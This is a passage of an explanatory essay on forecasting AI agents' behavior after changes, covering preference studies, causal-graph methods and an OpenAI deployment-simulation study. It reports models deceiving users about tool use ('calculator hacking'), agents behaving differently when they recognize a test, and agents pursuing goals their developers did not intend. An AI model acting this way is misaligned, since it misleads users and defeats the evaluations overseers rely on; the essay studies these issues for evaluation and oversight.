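Asking the models about their preferences worked worse than watching them play. Without a persona, all three answered 15 choice tests (ten established ones and five the researchers designed) as if they valued the other person's payoff about as much as their own. But in the games, the fitted weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. The gap remained in the final round, when there is nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't be the whole explanation.

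### Preferences that predict choices but not effort

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) argued that language models' choices between pairs of outcomes fit a utility function, and that the fit improves as models get larger. They also found some preferences that developers hadn't intended. If these utilities are deep parameters, an observer could use them to forecast what a model will do in situations unlike the tests.

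Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried one such forecast in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of people of one nationality or another, and fitted a utility ranking to each model's choices. The rankings predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4 percent.

Then they offered the outcomes as prizes. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. They told the model that each task was a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model wrote two versions for each task, one for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better, without seeing the prize.

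A win rate of 50 percent means the prize made no difference. The table gives the average over all models and tasks, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first version | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred prize against less preferred prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Added instruction to make an effort against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
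| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The effort instruction shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell the difference. Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the prizes had been too similar, but a larger difference in utility didn't raise the win rate. Letting the models reason before writing an essay didn't help either.

For these models, then, an observer shouldn't use the fitted utilities to forecast how hard a model will work on a text. The utilities may still help forecast other behavior, such as which supplier an agent picks or where it sends money, because those decisions look much more like the choices behind the ranking than writing a text does. The interval is also consistent with a small effect of up to about 3.6 percentage points, and Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models.

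The experiment also doesn't rule out that a model cares about the outcome but doesn't believe that the sponsor exists, or doesn't expect extra effort to change who wins. Such a model would have no reason to write better. The harmful prizes did lower the quality of the writing, which is some evidence against this explanation. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and a trained reluctance to help with a harmful cause could lower the quality even if the model had no belief about the sponsor.

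Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured a wider range of behavior. They ranked 72 possible donation recipients by each of five models' preferences, then tested the models in separate conversations. When a user asked which of two recipients to give money to, each model's advice followed its ranking almost exactly, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98 (1 means identical order). All five models also refused more often to give advice about recipients lower in their rankings.

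The ranking predicted much less about how well the models did their work. The researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models answered more accurately for recipients they preferred, by less than one percentage point, and one answered less accurately for them. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks with tools, but they had too few runs to detect a small one.

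Both studies fit the pattern that a measured preference predicts best when the new task resembles the one used to measure it. Recommending one of two charities is nearly the same task as preferring one of them. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* makes a related objection to earlier reports that models' self-descriptions don't match their behavior. Those reports relied on broad personality traits, which predict specific behavior weakly even in people. A narrower measure might predict better, but if it works only when the new situation closely matches the test, an observer can't use it to forecast far beyond the test.

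### When the observer doesn't know the beliefs either

So far, the observer has known what the agent believes about its surroundings. Usually the observer has to infer those beliefs too, and a choice can reflect either what the agent wants or what it expects.

Suppose a purchasing agent keeps spare stock, which costs 0.8 a week. One explanation is that it thinks a shortage has a 20 percent chance and would cost 5, and another is that it thinks the chance is 5 percent and the cost would be 20. The expected loss is 1 in both cases, so holding stock makes sense. Then the agent learns from a reliable forecast that the chance is 10 percent. Under the first explanation, the expected loss falls to 0.5 and the agent sells its stock. Under the second, the expected loss rises to 2 and the agent keeps it.

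Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, deal with this by measuring beliefs separately. They ask a language model how likely the possible facts are and what it would decide, then look for the preferences that best explain its decisions given those probabilities. But if the model states one probability and acts on another, the method will wrongly attribute the difference to its preferences.

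### What decisions reveal about beliefs

An observer can also infer an agent's beliefs from its decisions. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that if an agent decides optimally under a large enough set of changes to its environment, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct a *causal model* of that environment. Such a model describes which things affect which others and with what probabilities, so an observer can also use it to predict what happens when somebody intervenes.

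The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent has to say whether a delivery will be late and scores 1 for a correct answer. The observer wants to know the chance q that the agent gives to a late delivery. An experimenter announces that they will delay the delivery on purpose with probability p and otherwise leave it alone. The total chance of a late delivery is then

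p + (1 − p)q

The agent should switch from "on time" to "late" when p + (1 − p)q passes one half. If it switches at p = 0.375, then q must be 0.2, since 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. Next, the experimenter closes the port and repeats the test. If the agent now switches at p = 1/6, then q must be 0.4, so the agent expects closing the port to raise the chance of a late delivery from 0.2 to 0.4.

Richens and Everitt extend this to whole networks of causes, including causes the agent can't observe directly. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best ones, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. For small shortfalls, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to work out good decisions after such changes.

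The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The observer knows the agent's utility function.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the part of the environment that determines its payoff. A forecast of a delivery qualifies, but the Left/Right problem doesn't, because going Left changes where the agent ends up. Richens and Everitt expect that they could relax this.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
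- The agent does well under every change of a certain kind to any variable in the environment, and under every random mixture of such changes. They include forcing a variable to a value or shifting it by a fixed amount.
- The agent knows which change has occurred.

The theorem also excludes a few finely tuned environments, in which a cause never makes any difference to the best decision.

The first assumption is a problem for inferring both goals and beliefs from the same record. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards by assuming that beliefs are known, while this theorem requires known rewards to infer beliefs. Suppose the delivery agent loses twice as much when it misses a late delivery as when it raises a false alarm. It should then say "late" as soon as the chance of a late delivery passes one third. If it believes that q is 0.2, it switches at p = 1/6. An observer who assumes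 that it loses the same amount from either mistake will conclude that it believes q is 0.4.

The theorem's use in forecasting is limited even more by its assumption that the agent does well under all these changes. To know that the agent will, an observer must already have watched it adapt to many changes or have some other reason to trust that it can. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer kinds of change to still reveal part of the causal model, but the observer would still have to see it cope with those.

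A record from one regime can't supply this evidence. An agent that believes one delivery in five is late will always answer "on time" on an ordinary day, because that is its best answer. An agent with a fixed rule of answering "on time" leaves the same record. The second agent still answers "on time" when the experimenter announces that a delivery is certain to be late, so it has no switching point from which to infer a belief.

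## Forecasting what an agent will do after a change

An observer who can't work out an agent's goals and beliefs may still be able to find out which changes it responds to. A *mechanised causal graph* records these responses. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each event and an arrow from each cause to its effects. The mechanised version adds a second node for each event, representing the rule that produces it. One of these rules is the agent's decision rule, and an arrow into it from another rule means the agent would choose differently if that other rule changed.

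Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use the example of a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are

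going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

so it goes right. If an experimenter lowers the probability of cheese on the right from 0.9 to 0.1, and the mouse knows this, the two results trade places and the mouse goes left. The graph therefore gets an arrow from the rule that places the cheese to the mouse's decision rule. It gets another from the ice, because a mouse that knew it would slide the wrong way three times out of four would also go left. Lucas's θ(λ) is an arrow of the same kind, from the government's rule to the decision rules of households.

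To find out which rules an agent's decision rule depends on, the experimenter changes one rule at a time, holds the others fixed and checks whether the decision rule changes. A record from a single regime contains no such changes, so it can't be used to identify these dependencies.

Another experiment can test whether the agent values something for itself or only as a means. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice, so its position mattered to it only as a way to get cheese. The same test can expose a cached goal in the Left/Right problem. The experimenter makes T1 and T2 equally rewarding and then swaps the exits. A planner with current goals has no reason to change direction, but one that still pursues T1 will follow it to the other side.

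### Whether the agent knows in time

An arrow matters for a forecast only if the agent learns of the change before it acts. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, distinguish *pre-policy* interventions, which an agent knows about when it settles its decision rule, from *post-policy* ones, which leave the rule as it was. ("Policy" has its reinforcement-learning meaning here.)

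In their example, half of all workers are hard-working and half are lazy. Each worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm's automated hiring system is then given the worker's education but not their temperament. A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university reduces a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from turning a hard worker away.

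In one stable outcome, nobody goes to university and the system hires everyone, because the firm gains an average of 0.5 from hiring an applicant and loses an average of 0.5 from rejecting one. The system also has a rule for graduates but never uses it.

If somebody forces a worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge, the hiring system keeps its rule. If that rule is to reject graduates, the worker ends up with −1.5 on average, the cost of the degree. If the rule is to hire them, the worker gets 3.5. The theory allows both, and if no graduate has ever applied, the system's record doesn't show which to expect.

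In the other case, a lottery sends half of all workers to university, and the firm knows this before it sets the system's rule. A degree is now unrelated to temperament, so the best rule is to hire everyone. The average worker gets 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25.

These cases differ in both what happens to the workers and what the firm knows. To isolate the effect of the firm's knowledge, suppose somebody forces all workers to go to university and tells the firm. The system then hires them all and they get 3.5 on average, whereas they might have got −1.5 if the firm hadn't known.

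As Hammond and colleagues point out, the difference between pre-policy and post-policy cases depends on the information agents have when they decide, not on the order of events. An agent that ignores an announcement, like the language-model agents that kept writing "attendees", is therefore a post-policy case.

### What the graph leaves open

An arrow doesn't show how much the decision rule changes, so a household that changes its spending by a dollar gets the same arrow as one that changes it by a thousand.

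The graph also doesn't show how quickly the decision rule changes. Kenton and colleagues let the mouse learn about a change from repeated trials and measure its decision rule only after its learning has settled. By that standard, the graph has an arrow from the rewards to the decision rule of an agent that caches action values and sometimes experiments, even though the agent goes Left at first. The arrows also depend on what the observer counts as the agent. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat won't adapt, but a designer who knew about the change would have built a different one. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, where the training process would adapt but the trained system generally won't once it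 is frozen. A forecaster therefore can't use a graph that includes retraining to predict what the current version will do.

Using the graph also requires an assumption about how the agent chooses. Kenton and colleagues prove that their experiments recover the correct graph if, among other things, every agent makes the best available choice after every change. Hammond and colleagues put the assumption about choice in a separate part of the model, which lists the decision rules the agent might adopt in each set of circumstances. The list might contain only the best rules, or every rule that is good enough. After the reward change in the Left/Right problem, the reward is 2 for Right and 1 for Left, so an agent that accepts any reward within 1 of the best may keep going Left or switch to Right, and the forecast has to include both choices.

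Agents that all maximize expected payoff can still choose differently in the same graph, as MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) show in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. In Newcomb's problem, one of their cases, an agent can take a closed box alone or together with an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor that is right 99 percent of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

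An agent that considers only what its action causes takes both boxes, because the contents are already fixed and the open box adds $1,000 either way. An agent that treats its action as evidence about the prediction expects $990,000 from the closed box alone and $11,000 from both, so it takes only the closed box. People rarely face such predictors, but MacDermott and colleagues think AI systems might face them often, because others can copy or inspect their code. For example, a supplier could run a copy of a purchasing agent before setting a price.

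### Weighing the five kinds of agent

A forecaster who doesn't know how an agent chooses can assign a probability to each way it might choose. Hammond and colleagues note that their models allow this. The five kinds of agent in the Left/Right problem are a simple set of possibilities.

Suppose the observer wants to forecast the agent's first choice after the reward at T1 falls from 4 to 1. Three of the five kinds of agent still go Left (the frozen rule, the cached action values and the planner with a cached goal), and the other two go Right. The observer gives each kind a weight of 20 percent and assumes that any agent does the opposite of what its type implies 10 percent of the time. The chance that it goes Left is then

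0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

Before relying on this forecast, the observer runs a route-change test, and the agent goes Right. Both planners do this 90 percent of the time and the other three only 10 percent. To update the weights, the observer multiplies each one by the chance of what the agent did:

each planner: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

each of the others: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

These add up to 0.42, and dividing by that total gives new weights of about 43 percent for each planner and 5 percent for each of the others. The observer then resets the agent, so that it keeps nothing from the test, and runs another test that changes the reward in a way similar to the change being forecast. The agent goes Right again, and the observer updates the weights the same way.

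| Agent | Weight at the start | After the route-change test | After both tests | Chance of Left in the target case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen rule | 20% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 90% |
| Cached action values | 20% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 90% |
| Successor representation | 20% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 10% |
| Planner with current goals | 20% | 42.9% | 80.2% | 10% |
| Planner with a cached goal | 20% | 42.9% | 8.9% | 90% |
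| **Forecast that it goes Left** | **58%** | **52%** | **19%** | |

The last two forecasts are

after the route-change test: 0.524 × 0.9 + 0.476 × 0.1 = 0.52

after both tests: 0.109 × 0.9 + 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.19

The observer learned a lot about the agent from the route-change test and now thinks it is 86 percent likely to be a planner. But the forecast hardly changed, because the observer still doesn't know what the agent is planning for. The reward-change test alone would have lowered the forecast to 21 percent, nearly as low as both tests together. A forecaster with time for only one test should therefore test the kind of change that deployment will bring, even if another test looks harder.

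The 19 percent forecast holds only if the agent is of the same type in the test and in the target case. Suppose there is an even chance that it isn't, in which case the observer is back to the original 58 percent. The forecast is then 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.58, or about 38 percent, which loses half of the improvement from the two tests. An agent's type can change if the developer switches off its learning before release. A language model might also plan when its context is short but copy its earlier actions when the context is long.

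The forecast applies only to the first choice. With a learning rate of 0.5, the cached-value agent normally switches to Right by its third choice. An observer who has run no tests would forecast a 42 percent chance that the agent goes Left on that third choice (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1).

If a firm runs a hundred copies of the agent, they are presumably all of the same type, so there is a 60 percent chance that about 90 of them go Left and a 40 percent chance that about 10 do. The 58 percent is the weighted average of these two cases, so the firm shouldn't expect about 58 copies to go Left. After both tests, there is still an 11 percent chance that about 90 go Left. If going Left is expensive, the firm should plan for that case as well as the average.

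### From tests to deployment

Moving an agent from tests into use can change its regime even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a firm tests a purchasing agent on fifty orders of about $100 each, in a copy of its ordering system, with a person making every payment. It then lets the agent place orders of $50,000 and pay for them itself, for months at a time. With more money at stake, an agent that weighs effort against benefit may compare prices more carefully. The longer run gives the agent a long record of its own past orders to copy. Suppliers' real websites break and change in ways that the test copy didn't. The tests also contain no record of how the agent uses its new permission to make payments. Finally, an agent that recognizes a test may behave differently in it than in use.

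In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI checked how well forecasts from pre-release tests matched a model's later behavior. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The share of replies with each kind of misbehavior was the forecast for the new model. After the release, they applied the same grader to real conversations with that model. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

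They compared these forecasts with OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehavior that both methods covered and whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 percent of the time. The standard tests did so 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. In this comparison, difficult prompts were a poor guide to whether behavior in ordinary use would get better or worse, though they may still show what a model does under pressure.

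For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. An overall accuracy score can therefore hide a method's advantage in cases where rates change.

Williams and colleagues made their largest error in predicting what they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

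To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, so that only the technical setup differed from real use. That difference was the main cause of most of the largest errors, including this one. With a perfect copy of the real setup, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that the main problem was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the released product's, and they have since fixed this.

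This check is closer to Lucas's problem than the main forecast is, because the agent stays the same while its surroundings change. The main forecast is about a new model in conversations much like the old ones, so the agent changes more than its surroundings do. In the check, a difference the researchers hadn't meant to introduce was enough to greatly change how often the model misbehaved.

They also repeated the forecasts with test conversations that were less like real use, taken from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts of which of two models would do better were right 64 percent of the time. The older conversations were still somewhat useful for predicting current use, but less so than recent ones.

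The study has limits that matter for forecasting agents. It comes from the models' developer, and its forecasts for public releases concern a single reply in an ordinary chat. Williams and colleagues also warn against treating the results as evidence about large jumps in a model's abilities. Simulations can also miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10 percent chance of containing even one case.

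Agents that use tools are harder to test, because an unreleased agent with access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. A third model was shown the real ending of a session next to a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce, when the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of online services. When the researchers simulated the same model that had run the real sessions, the rates of misbehavior were also similar to the real ones. But a convincing response may not be what the real tool would have returned, and the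 simulator has less relevant information when a new model takes a very different path from the old one.

### When the record supports only a range

Sometimes an observer knows exactly what will change but has never seen the agent under the new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what the agent's past behavior implies about what it will do in such cases. They assume that the agent maximizes its expected payoff and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions were correct in the old environment.

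Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It will soon see patients who also take a drug that keeps their blood pressure healthy. In its record, 40 percent of patients had healthy blood pressure without the drug. All of these did well on treatment 1, and half of them did well on treatment 0. The record doesn't show how the other 60 percent would have done if a drug had corrected their blood pressure. They may differ from the first group in ways that nobody recorded, so the AI could believe anything between "none of them would do well" and "all of them would". Its belief about a treatment's success rate under the new conditions therefore lies between

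lowest: share of all patients who had healthy blood pressure and did well

highest: the lowest value + share of patients without healthy blood pressure

This gives a range of 0.4 to 1.0 for treatment 1 and 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose, even though treatment 1 did better among the patients who most resemble the new ones.

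The width of each range equals the share of past cases in which the new condition didn't hold. If 90 percent of patients had already had healthy blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the ranges would be 0.90 to 1.00 and 0.45 to 0.55, and the AI would have to choose treatment 1. With these success rates, the forecast is certain if the new condition held in more than two thirds of past cases. If the condition never held, both ranges run from 0 to 1, and the record can't be used to predict the AI's choice.

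Observing the agent in several environments narrows the ranges, because the observer can take the highest lower limit from one environment and the lowest upper limit from another. For example, if nobody has tested the purchasing agent with large orders on the new website, tests with large orders on the old website and small orders on the new one still give some information about what it would do.

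The ranges widen if the agent pursues something slightly different from the payoff that the observer measures, as a planner with a cached goal does. In the original example, the AI could believe that treatment 1 is anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than treatment 0. Suppose the AI has its own idea of health, and the observer knows only that when a patient is healthy by the measured standard, the AI agrees at least 90 percent of the time. The range then widens to between 0.64 worse and 0.82 better. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's idea of health relates to the measured one, the record doesn't narrow the range at all.

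Bellot and colleagues prove that an agent's past behavior also can't be used to rule out any choice if the agent learns that something will change but not how. For example, if a hospital tells the AI only that the next group of patients will be different, the hospital can't use the AI's past decisions to exclude anything it might choose. Data on the new patients can make a forecast possible again, if the AI has the data too.

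The firm with the purchasing agent could justify a single forecast for large orders if the same version had already placed many of them in tests, with the real tools and a similarly long record in its context, and had switched suppliers when prices changed. The forecast would be more convincing if earlier forecasts made the same way had been right. If the firm has tested large orders and long runs only separately, it should forecast a range. The agent has never made payments, and its past orders don't justify ruling out any outcome there, so the firm should start with payments it can afford to lose.
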